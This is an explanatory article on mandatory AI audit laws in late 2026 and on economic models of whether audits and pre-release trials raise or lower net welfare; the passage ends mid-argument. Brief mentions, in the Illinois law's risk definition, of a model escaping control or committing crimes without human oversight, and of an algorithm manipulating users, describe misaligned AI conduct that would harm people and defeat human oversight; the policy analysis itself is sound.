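# When mandatory AI auditing reduces adoption enough to lower net welfare

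## What is a mandatory AI audit, and who has to undergo one?

A mandatory AI audit is a legally required check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the company that builds it, that ends in a reported finding. New York City began enforcing an audit law for hiring software in 2023. The European Union will require audits for a long list of "high-risk" systems from December 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028. Legislators expect audits to catch faults before they hurt anyone. But audits take money and time, so a business may decide not to adopt a useful system. Whether a mandate does more good than harm depends first on what the law requires and who must comply.

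### What counts as an audit

*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with relevant principles, regulations or norms. An auditor gathers evidence from records, interviews, test results and sometimes the system itself, compares it with stated criteria and reports the result. An audit mandate is a legal duty to undergo such a check before or after a system goes into use.

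Auditing is distinct from testing and certification, which often go by the same name. Testing measures how a system behaves, for example how often a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. The result becomes part of an audit only when somebody compares it with a requirement and reports the outcome. Some audits involve no testing, because the auditor's task is to check whether a company followed its own procedures. Certification comes after an audit. A certificate, usually valid for a fixed period, shows buyers that a system or firm met a standard, so they don't need to read the auditor's report.

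Disclosure rules are less demanding than mandatory audits because a company must publish information about its systems, but nobody outside has to check it. According to the law firm Cooley's commentary *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, whereas Illinois has added verification by an outsider.

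In a self-assessment, the firm's own staff apply the criteria, while a third-party audit gives that job to a body independent of the firm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) credits outside assessors with fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal reviewers. It also warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, a problem that independence alone does not solve.

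In European law, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements is called a conformity assessment. Depending on the product, either the provider (the EU's word for the developer or seller) or an outside body carries it out. Mökander and colleagues argued that the 2021 proposal for the AI Act amounted to a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, described in other terms. On that reading, a provider's internal conformity assessment is an audit, though not a third-party one. The distinction affects any estimate of costs and benefits, since an internal check is likely to be cheaper and easier to skew in the provider's favor.

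### Three things an auditor can examine

An audit can examine a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. AI laws have so far focused on three objects, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

An audit can examine a single deployed system, such as the software an employer uses to rank job applicants. The auditor looks at the tool's results, often using data from its actual use. The public can infer little from a favorable audit about the vendor's other products, and only somewhat more about how the same tool would perform with a different pool of applicants.

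Product-safety law sets the same requirements for every product in a category the legislator names, such as AI systems that grade exams or steer a medical device. Much of the evidence that a system meets these requirements is paperwork about its design, risk management and testing. The number of audits grows with the number of products, regardless of how many users each product has.

The remaining kind of audit examines the safety practices of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor checks whether the company has procedures for finding dangerous capabilities, whether staff follow them, and who has the authority to stop a release. A clean report shows that the company did what it said it would do, but its procedures may still be too weak to ensure that its models are safe.

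### Harm, adoption and net welfare

The net welfare effect of an audit mandate is the sum of the benefits to everyone it affects, minus the harms they suffer and the resources used up. Payments from one party to another cancel out. If a regulator fines a developer $1 million, the treasury gains what the developer loses. An audit fee is a real cost to the extent that it pays for work, because the engineers and lawyers who spend three weeks on an audit could have spent that time on something else. Any part of the fee that the auditor keeps as profit is a transfer.

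External harm is harm to people other than the system's developer, its deployer (whoever puts it to use) and its user. Companies have much weaker reasons to fix faults that harm outsiders than faults that drive away their own customers, so the case for mandatory audits is strongest where external harm is large.

Adoption means how widely people and organisations use AI systems. More adoption can be worse, because a harmful system does more damage the more widely it is used. The losses that count against a mandate come from deterred deployments, which are useful deployments that would have gone ahead if not for the mandate.

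A hypothetical supermarket chain uses software to screen thousands of job applications a month. An audit finds that the software marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, which shuts out many mothers who would have done the job well, and the vendor removes the rule. The rejected applicants had not chosen the software and would probably never have learned why they heard nothing, so without the audit the fault might have lasted for years.

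Suppose the manager of a cleaning company with thirty employees wants a tool that can read job applications in languages she does not speak. The tool works well and would give applicants with poor English a fairer hearing. But the law requires an audit that would cost more than the tool would save the company, so she keeps reading only the applications she can read. The resulting loss does not appear in any record, and part of it falls on applicants who had no say in the decision.

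### What the law requires in late 2026

Fewer laws require audits than the volume of legislation suggests. Of the six measures below, the first three impose a check on AI developers or deployers, while the California and Virginia measures deal with the auditors.

| Law | Whom it binds | What gets checked | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models | Compliance with safety-framework duties; internal controls | The developer | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
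| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | The employer or the tool's vendor | Within the year before use; enforcement since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy | The provider | Before sale or use, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
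| California SB 813 | No developer or deployer; auditors may seek a state designation | The auditor's expertise and independence | A firm that chooses to hire a designated auditor | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | The auditor's registration and conduct | The auditor, through annual fees | From 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody in the private sector | Nothing yet; the law orders a study of auditor licensing | No private party | A licensing bill may follow in early 2027 |

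Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law resembles California's and New York's in most respects, but it is the only one of the three that requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as likely to be covered. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the law is not aimed at the AI tools that most businesses build or customise for themselves.

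The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities are dangerous. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

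The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor receives unredacted documents, if necessary on the developer's premises and under rules against copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit is required every year regardless of when the company releases models, so a new model does not have to wait for a favourable audit. A developer that fails to commission the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for any repeat, according to Levi and colleagues. These sums are small for companies of this size, and the published report may influence them more than the fine.

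The Illinois General Assembly also let developers avoid duplicate work. If a federal law or guidance document comes to require equivalent audits and incident reports, the state agency can designate it, and developers may then follow it instead of the state rules.

California's two statutes of September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require audits. The enacted text of one, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The law expressly does not require an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state. It does offer a mild incentive to get one, because an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the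 scheme a voluntary framework and says it starts on 1 January.

The companion law is stricter, but only for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that day no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. Registered auditors must follow independence rules and give the client a signed report. The first Illinois audits are therefore due a year before California has to open its registry.

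Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports third-party audit laws.

**New York City.** Local Law 144 of 2021 is the oldest of these mandates and the narrowest. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and give candidates notice. The auditor's central calculation is simple. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members whom the tool selects, and the impact ratio is

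impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group.

Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law, and the audit does not test whether the tool picks good employees. The employer is responsible for complying even when a vendor has commissioned one audit for many customers. Employers have some discretion to decide that the law does not cover their software.

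The European Union's AI Act covers far more systems than any American law. Its high-risk list includes AI used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, according to the article on scope in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act.

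Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and education tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside check. They examine their own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a "notified body", unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, which for many medical devices already includes a notified body. The provider bears the cost in every case, either in staff time or as a fee.

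These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The EU delayed them partly because many of the technical standards and guidelines that providers must assess their systems against did not yet exist.

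The amendments changed the mandate's scope as well as its timing. They removed machinery from the list of products whose AI safety components must meet the full set of high-risk rules, leaving it to separate legislation. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer automatically counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger health or safety. Small and medium-sized firms may keep simpler documentation, although White & Case notes that many of the substantive requirements remain.

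Colorado looked likely to become the first American state with broad duties for high-risk AI. Its 2024 law would have required companies that use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans to complete a yearly impact assessment, a form of self-assessment. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state scrapped the law before its start date of 30 June 2026. The replacement drops the assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

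Congress had enacted no audit mandate for frontier developers by early December 2026. A June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but it has no legal force.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls, have an internal team verify that those controls work, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and put an independent board committee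 in charge of the whole arrangement.

The accord creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". They add that the companies already take some of these steps or had previously promised to. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the section on outside assessors does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter definitions, but the accord does lack them, and two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

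The accord also makes it harder to estimate what a legal mandate adds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all now promised to bring in an external auditor. If they keep that promise, the Illinois law will cost them less than the full price of an audit, since they would have paid for much of one anyway. For the same reason, the law will prevent less harm than a comparison with no audit would suggest.

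### Why scope matters

The same spending on an audit is a heavier burden for a smaller company. The Illinois law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, each $1 million spent on an audit is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A software vendor with $1 million in revenue would reach the same share by spending $2,000. Much of the work in an audit does not shrink with the size of the client, because someone has to learn the system, collect the records and write the report however many customers the product has.

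A frontier audit therefore falls on a handful of very rich firms, which are unlikely to abandon a product because of the fee. Delay would be the greater danger, because thousands of other businesses build on a few frontier models, and a rule that blocked a release until an auditor had finished would delay them all at once. Illinois avoided this by requiring audits by set dates rather than before each release.

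A mandate for individual systems or product classes can apply to thousands of developers and deployers, many of them small, and each decides separately whether a tool is still worth having with the added cost of an audit. The harms also differ, since the Illinois law addresses rare events that could kill dozens of people, while a hiring audit addresses unfair rejections that are individually much less serious but may happen every day. Desai warns that even voluntary assessments would leave gaps across the market if the process were too expensive for smaller firms.

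## How can an audit that is worth its fee still lower welfare?

A business deciding whether to adopt an AI tool compares the cost of the audit with its own gains from the tool, and has little reason to count the tool's effects on anyone else. A mandate can therefore lower net welfare by deterring deployments that would have benefited other people, even if every audit that takes place prevents more harm than it costs.

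Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, traces the argument to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who in 1844 wanted a rule for deciding which bridges were worth building. An owner who charges everyone the same toll collects less than the bridge is worth to the people who cross it, since many would have paid more. Romer then adds a tax on the tolls. As long as the owner can still cover the cost of building, the tax only moves money from the owner to the government. Once the tax takes the owner's revenue below that cost, nobody builds the bridge and the travellers lose everything they would have gained from it. Romer points out that an unbuilt bridge is easy to overlook, and lists "bureaucratic regulation" among the burdens that can work like this tax.

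The size of the loss depends on whether the burden shrinks existing activity or prevents new activity. In the usual economic model, where the set of products is fixed, the loss from a tariff is on the order of the square of the tariff rate, or about 1% for a 10% tariff. Romer calculates that if the tariff can also keep new products out, the loss can be as much as twice the rate, or 20% of national income. That figure comes from a stylised model of a developing country, but a modest audit fee can do more damage than its size suggests for the same reason.

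### The break-even condition

Unlike Romer's tax, an audit uses up labor and prevents harm. The welfare calculation has to include both, along with the deployments that never happen.

Take all the deployments that would go ahead without a mandate. Each contributes its total value, meaning the benefits to the developer, the deployer and the users after running costs, minus its external harm. A mandate splits them into those that continue and those that stop. A deployment that continues causes less harm but has to bear the cost of an audit. One that stops produces neither value nor harm. Adding up the changes gives

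change in net welfare = (harm prevented in continuing deployments − cost of auditing them) − (value of deterred deployments − harm they would have caused).

An audit is "worth its fee" when the first bracket is positive, but the mandate still lowers net welfare if the second bracket is larger than the first. The second bracket can be negative, because stopping a deployment whose harm exceeds its value is a gain.

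A model can easily include only the first bracket. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses an AI vendor that chooses how much to spend on reducing harm, knowing that it will pay penalties only if somebody can produce evidence against it. Independent audits make such evidence more likely, so the vendor does more to prevent harm. Welfare, defined as the value of adoption minus expected harm and real resource costs, rises. In the paper's worked example, strong audits combined with easier switching between vendors cut the probability of harm from 0.37 to zero.

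These results hold only if the vendor stays in the market, and an appendix gives the condition for staying. In the worked example, the vendor must gain at least 0.20 from adoption (in the model's units) to take part under the reform, compared with about 0.12 before it, so a vendor that gains 0.15 would leave. The condition does not include the customer's benefit, so the vendor would leave even if the product were worth a great deal to the customer.

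### An illustrative example

This example uses illustrative figures in thousands of dollars. Each potential deployment is one firm's decision whether to use an AI system. The total value of a deployment, *v*, is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so there are as many deployments worth about 10 as about 90. Every deployment causes external harm of 20. An audit costs 8 and prevents half of that harm, or 10.

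The firm making the decision receives a share *s* of the total value, called the captured share. It pays for the whole audit and bears none of the external harm.

Without a mandate, a firm deploys whenever its return is positive, so every firm deploys. The average value is 50 and the harm is 20, so average welfare per potential deployment is 50 − 20 = 30.

With a mandate, a firm deploys only if *s* × *v* is at least 8, which means *v* must be at least 8 ÷ *s*. Each deployment still causes 10 of harm and its audit costs 8, so its net value to society is *v* − 18.

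Suppose first that firms capture a quarter of the value. The threshold is 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32, so deployments worth less than 32 stop and 68% continue. Those that continue range from 32 to 100 and are worth 66 on average. Average welfare across all potential deployments, counting the stopped ones as zero, is

0.68 × (66 − 18) = 32.64.

The mandate has raised welfare by 2.64, although almost a third of deployments have disappeared.

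Now let firms capture 16% and change nothing else. The threshold rises to 8 ÷ 0.16 = 50, half of the deployments stop, and the rest are worth 75 on average. Average welfare is

0.5 × (75 − 18) = 28.5.

This is 1.5 below the level without a mandate, even though each audit performed still prevents 10 of harm for 8.

The break-even share lies between the two. Call the threshold *T*. The fraction of deployments that continue is (100 − *T*) ÷ 100, and their average value is (100 + *T*) ÷ 2. Average welfare is therefore

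(100 − *T*)/100 × ((100 + *T*)/2 − 18) = 32 + 0.18*T* − *T*²/200.

Setting this equal to 30 gives *T*² − 36*T* − 400 = 0, whose positive solution is *T* ≈ 44.9. A captured share of 8 ÷ 44.9, or about 0.18, produces this threshold.

| Captured share | Deployments stop below | Share that continue | Net gain from audits performed | Effect of deterred deployments | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
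| 0.44 | 18 | 82% | +1.64 | +1.98 | +3.62 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 68% | +1.36 | +1.28 | +2.64 |
| 0.18 | 45 | 55% | +1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 50 | 50% | +1.00 | −2.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 0% | 0 | −30.00 | −30.00 |

### Why a fall in adoption proves nothing by itself

With a captured share of 0.25, the deterred deployments are worth 16 on average and would each have caused 20 of harm, so society is better off without them as a group. The 20% of potential deployments worth less than 20 do more harm than good, and stopping them gains 2.00. Another 12%, worth between 20 and 32, would have done more good than harm even without an audit, and stopping them loses 0.72. This leaves the net gain of 1.28 shown in the table.

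At a share of 0.16, the mandate still stops the harmful 20% of deployments, but it also stops another 30% that would have been useful, at a loss of 4.50. A survey showing that adoption fell by a third or a half would not be enough to determine which of these situations a country was in. That would require estimating the value and harm of the deployments that did not happen. The largest gain in the table comes with an 18% fall in adoption, and it exceeds the gain of 2 that the same audits would bring if they deterred nobody.

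An audit causes two losses, the work it uses up and the deployments it deters, and one can fall while the other rises. If the government paid for the audits, no firm would have a reason to stop deploying, and welfare would be 50 − 18 = 32 whatever the captured share, leaving aside the cost of raising the taxes. At a share of 0.16, that turns a loss of 1.5 into a gain of 2, even though auditors do more work. At a share of 0.25, it reduces the gain from 2.64 to 2, because free audits bring back systems that are not worth having.

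A fee can also deter more deployments than the audit's resource cost alone would. If half of the 8 were the auditor's profit, firms would face the same bill and stop the same deployments, but only 4 would pay for audit work. At a share of 0.16, welfare would then be 0.5 × (75 − 14) = 30.5, just above the level without a mandate.

### How much of the value do innovators capture?

The result in the example depends on the captured share, and the best-known estimate of that share is very low. Nordhaus (2004) found that innovators captured only around 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), covers major industries as well as the non-farm business economy and again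 describes the innovators' share as minuscule.

If firms captured only 3% of the value they created, no firm in the example would deploy anything. The best deployment, worth 100, would bring its owner 3 and require an audit costing 8, so the mandate would eliminate the entire 30. A deployment's value must exceed the audit cost divided by the captured share for the firm to profit, so a $240 audit at a share of 3% deters as many deployments as an $8,000 audit would if firms kept all the value.

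Estimates vary across kinds of innovation. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, studied the HIV/AIDS drugs that came on the market from the late 1980s. They estimated that the extra years of life were worth about $1.33 trillion to patients. They put the drug companies' gain at $63 billion, or roughly 5% of the total, by subtracting production costs of about 15% from the $74 billion present value of sales.

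They did not subtract the cost of research. That is appropriate for a company whose drug already exists, because it can't recover its research spending by keeping the drug off the market. A company that hasn't started its research must pay for it out of the same 5%, so the prospect of an audit deters that company more easily.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, find a much higher share. Using three decades of data on listed American firms, they estimate that an extra dollar of research and development returns 14% to the firm that spends it and 58% to society, so the firm gets about a quarter of the social return. In the example, that share would make the mandate comfortably beneficial. But they measure spillovers between firms, using market value, patents and productivity, so they probably miss much of what consumers gain.

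*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates returns across the whole economy, accounting for imitation and for the business that innovators take from rivals. It concludes that the benefits are many times the investment costs. The paper doesn't estimate what share of the benefits innovators capture, but its result makes it hard to dismiss the large benefits they aren't paid for as an artefact of one method.

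The early figures for chatbots look more like Nordhaus's than like those of Lucking and colleagues. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked a sample of American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. The answers imply an average value of $124.50 a month beyond what people pay, or about $172 billion a year across the country. Worldwide consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion in 2025, which suggests that the companies receive at most 8% of the value. Their share of profit would be lower, since running the models is expensive.

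Collis, one of the survey's economists, had earlier estimated the consumers' share at about 93% for 2024, using American revenue. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, estimated the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user was slightly lower than in March.

A minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the estimate. Half of the users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If everyone valued the tools at that median, the surplus would be about $16 billion, close to what the companies earn. The survey question was also hypothetical, and it covered only people's own use, so it leaves out company profits, harm to outsiders and most of what businesses gain.

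Extending these findings from chatbots to the systems that audit laws cover is a further step. None of these studies measures hiring software, credit scoring or medical devices, and they mostly measure the share of the benefit captured by the innovator, who doesn't always make the decision. Under New York City's law, the employer decides whether to use an audited tool. An employer that saves 20 hours of staff time a month keeps that saving, at least at first, so it could capture well over 3% of the benefit.

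Competition may then take the saving away from the buyer. In one of Romer's models, a company sells a new kind of machine to manufacturers that compete with one another. The seller gets a fraction of the extra output, the manufacturers only break even, and workers get the rest through higher wages. A low share for the seller therefore doesn't guarantee a high share for the buyer.

The share can rise too. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps develop a successful drug. The model's owner might earn only a usage fee, or might also receive royalties or a stake in the drug. The outcome depends partly on who controls the other assets needed to bring the drug to market.

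On this evidence, the captured share for AI is more likely below 0.18 than above it, at least for developers of widely used tools. This doesn't mean that most audit mandates do harm, because the 0.18 break-even assumes an audit costing 8 and deployments worth at most 100. The fee is trivial for a frontier developer, even one with a captured share of 3%. The low estimates matter most for systems with few customers or thin margins, whose owners might make only a few thousand dollars from a tool that is worth far more to other people.

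### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that audits cause no delay. Suppose instead that a system must wait a month for an auditor, that it will be obsolete in two years, and that its value and harm arise evenly over that period. At a captured share of 0.25, the average continuing deployment is worth 66 and still causes 10 of harm after its audit, for a net value of 56. A month's wait loses society a twenty-fourth of that, about 2.3, which is more than the audit's net benefit of 2.

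**Market power.** In the example, the firm's income is always a share of the new value it creates. In reality, some income is taken from rivals, which economists call business stealing. An AI tool that moves customers from one shop to another can be very profitable while creating almost no value. Firms would still adopt such a tool under an audit fee that stopped them from adopting a more useful but less profitable one. Lucking and colleagues found that business stealing was real but smaller than the benefits that research brought to other firms. The mandate can also increase market power if the fee drives out some sellers and lets the rest charge more.

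**Differing harms.** The example assumes that every deployment causes the same harm. If harm varies independently of value, the average result doesn't change, but any link between the two can change it. Suppose the captured share stays at 0.25 and the average harm at 20, but all the harm comes from deployments worth more than 32, at about 29.4 each. The fee then stops only harmless systems, and the mandate's gain of 2.64 becomes a loss of 0.56. If all the harm instead came from deployments worth less than 32, the gain would be 9.44. In the first case, exempting the harmless systems would turn the loss into a gain of 4.56, so legislators may achieve more with a well-drawn list of high-risk uses than with a cheaper audit.

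An expected harm of 20 could be a certain loss of $20,000 or a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $200 million catastrophe. Nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the second probability. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be 200, and no deployment in the example would be worth having, even after an audit that halved the risk. Deterring all of them would then be the mandate's main benefit. A tenfold error is entirely possible for a frontier model, but unlikely for a hiring tool that rejects thousands of applicants a month, because an auditor can count the rejections.

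## Should AI be tested before release, or released and watched?

A test before release is useful only if its result could change what happens next. Holding back a system that will almost certainly do more good than harm mostly delays the good. But if a system might do serious harm that nobody could reverse, a test may be the only chance to discover the danger in time. The example in the previous section treated the amount of harm as known. Several economists have modelled the choice a regulator faces when the amount is unknown, and they disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether a release can be undone.

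### When a limited trial beats immediate release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a developer with a finished algorithm and a population of *N* households. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell the algorithm to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users. A trial may reveal how harmful the algorithm is, and is more likely to do so with more users. In the second period, the algorithm either goes on sale to everyone or comes off the market. The developer expects less harm than the rest of society does.

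Economists call someone who counts everybody's gains and losses a planner. In this model, the planner releases the algorithm to everyone at once if

σ² ≤ (*u* − *h*) ÷ (*N* + χ)

and otherwise starts with a trial. Here *u* is the value to a household of using the algorithm for one period, and *h* is the expected harm to the user, for example from being manipulated into bad decisions. The expected harm that each additional user imposes on every household, including those that never use the algorithm, is σ². The developer may suffer from this harm too. The symbol χ equals 1 if it suffers as much as a household does and 0 if it does not suffer at all. The rule says to release the algorithm if a typical user's net benefit, *u* − *h*, at least covers the harm that one more user does to everybody.

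Guerreiro and colleagues call σ² "uncertainty". They assume that the algorithm's effects average zero but can deviate in either direction, and that the harm is the square of the deviation. The variance therefore equals the expected harm, so the rule treats a small, certain harm the same as a large, unlikely one with the same expected harm.

Suppose that *u* − *h* is 10, *N* is 99 and χ is 1. The planner's threshold is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. The developer charges each user 10 and counts only the harm to itself, so its threshold is 10, which is 100 times the planner's. Between the two thresholds, the developer would sell everyone an algorithm that the planner would try out first. The gap widens if users overlook the harm to themselves, because they will then pay the full *u*.

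Developers sometimes limit a release without being required to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a trial meant to reveal risks. A mandate adds less where companies already run such trials.

Below the threshold of 0.1, the planner doesn't need a trial to get valuable information about harm, because a full release produces it too. A law that required a trial for every algorithm would therefore be wasteful for the safer ones. With a σ² of 0.05, for example, each household left out of the trial would have gained 10 from using the algorithm, and that use would have caused an expected harm of 100 × 0.05 = 5, so society loses 5 per excluded household in the first period. The model weights the first period by 1 − β and the second by β, so if the first period counts for a tenth of the total,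 the weighted loss is 0.5 per excluded household. A small trial may also miss a problem that a full release would have exposed.

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), argued that always requiring a trial is nearly optimal in practice, because trials usually take up only a small fraction of an algorithm's useful life. That is less convincing for a system that becomes obsolete in two years, since a six-month trial would take up a quarter of that time.

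### Caps, taxes and liability compared

Now suppose that society puts the chance that an algorithm is harmful at 20%, while the developer puts it at 5%. If the algorithm is harmful, each user would impose a harm of 1 on every household and on the developer. Otherwise it does no harm. By society's estimate, the expected harm is 0.2, which is above the planner's threshold. The two periods count equally. A successful trial reveals whether the algorithm is harmful, and the chance of success is the square root of the share of households taking part.

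Society estimates that each trial user gains 10 but causes an expected harm of 20, a net loss of 10. A successful trial is worth 8 per household in the second period, because there is an 80% chance that the algorithm is safe and brings everyone 10. Balancing the trial's losses against the value of success gives a trial of about 16 households with a 40% chance of success. The table compares everyone's total expected gains over both periods under this policy and the alternatives.

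| Policy | Users in first period | Gain if society is right about the risk | Gain if the developer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 99 | −1,980 | +990 |
| Liability for all harm | 99 | −198 | +1,436 |
| Tax equal to the regulator's estimate of harm to households | 23 | +152 | +569 |
| Capped trial, then approval | 16 | +158 | +455 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without regulation, the developer sells to everyone and keeps selling even if it learns that the algorithm is harmful, because its own loss of 1 per user is smaller than the price of 10.

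Liability makes the developer pay for the harm after it happens. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this would be enough if the developer and society agreed about the risk, because the developer would then weigh the same costs as the planner. But a developer that puts the risk at 5% expects a total cost of only 5 per user, including its own loss, and releases the algorithm at once. Liability still makes it withdraw the algorithm in the second period if the harm turns out to be real.

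If the regulator charges a tax in advance, it can use its own estimate to set the tax, which prevents the early full release. The trial is still too large, because an optimistic developer expects good news and will pay more to get it. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic if asked, because pessimists would pay less tax.

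The cap avoids the problem because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants a trial at least as large as the planner's. The cap therefore limits all of them, and the regulator doesn't need to know their private beliefs. After the trial, the regulator approves the algorithm if the updated estimate of harm passes the planner's rule. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy reaches the social optimum, while a flat per-user tax generally does not, though in the example society loses only 6 of the 158 under this tax. They also acknowledge that a tax can do as well as the cap if it jumps sharply when a developer departs from the right trial size.

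The proof measures welfare by the planner's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk instead, liability is the best policy in the table, and the capped trial does worse than no regulation. The argument for approval is therefore strongest where regulators have good reason to trust their own estimate of the harm more than the developer's.

None of the audit laws described earlier combines a capped trial with a regulator's approval in this way. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for testing products before full deployment, a closer match. Unlike many audits, a trial is meant to produce evidence about harms that nobody yet understands. An auditor can check a company's paperwork without learning anything new about those harms.

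### When the developer cannot pay

The 2023 version by Guerreiro and colleagues reaches a different conclusion about approval. In that model, developer and regulator agree about the risks, but the developer also chooses how novel an algorithm to build. More novel algorithms are more useful, but their harms are more uncertain. Testing followed by approval is not enough, because the regulator can block the worst algorithms but those it approves still do some harm to other people. The developer largely ignores this harm when deciding what to build, so it aims for more novelty than the planner would.

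Full liability solves this problem as long as the developer can pay. Suppose instead that the developer can lose no more than its revenue. If an algorithm earns 10 per user and has a 1% chance of causing harm of 5,000 per user, the expected harm is 50 per user, but the developer's expected liability is only 0.10, so the developer has almost no financial reason to withhold the algorithm.

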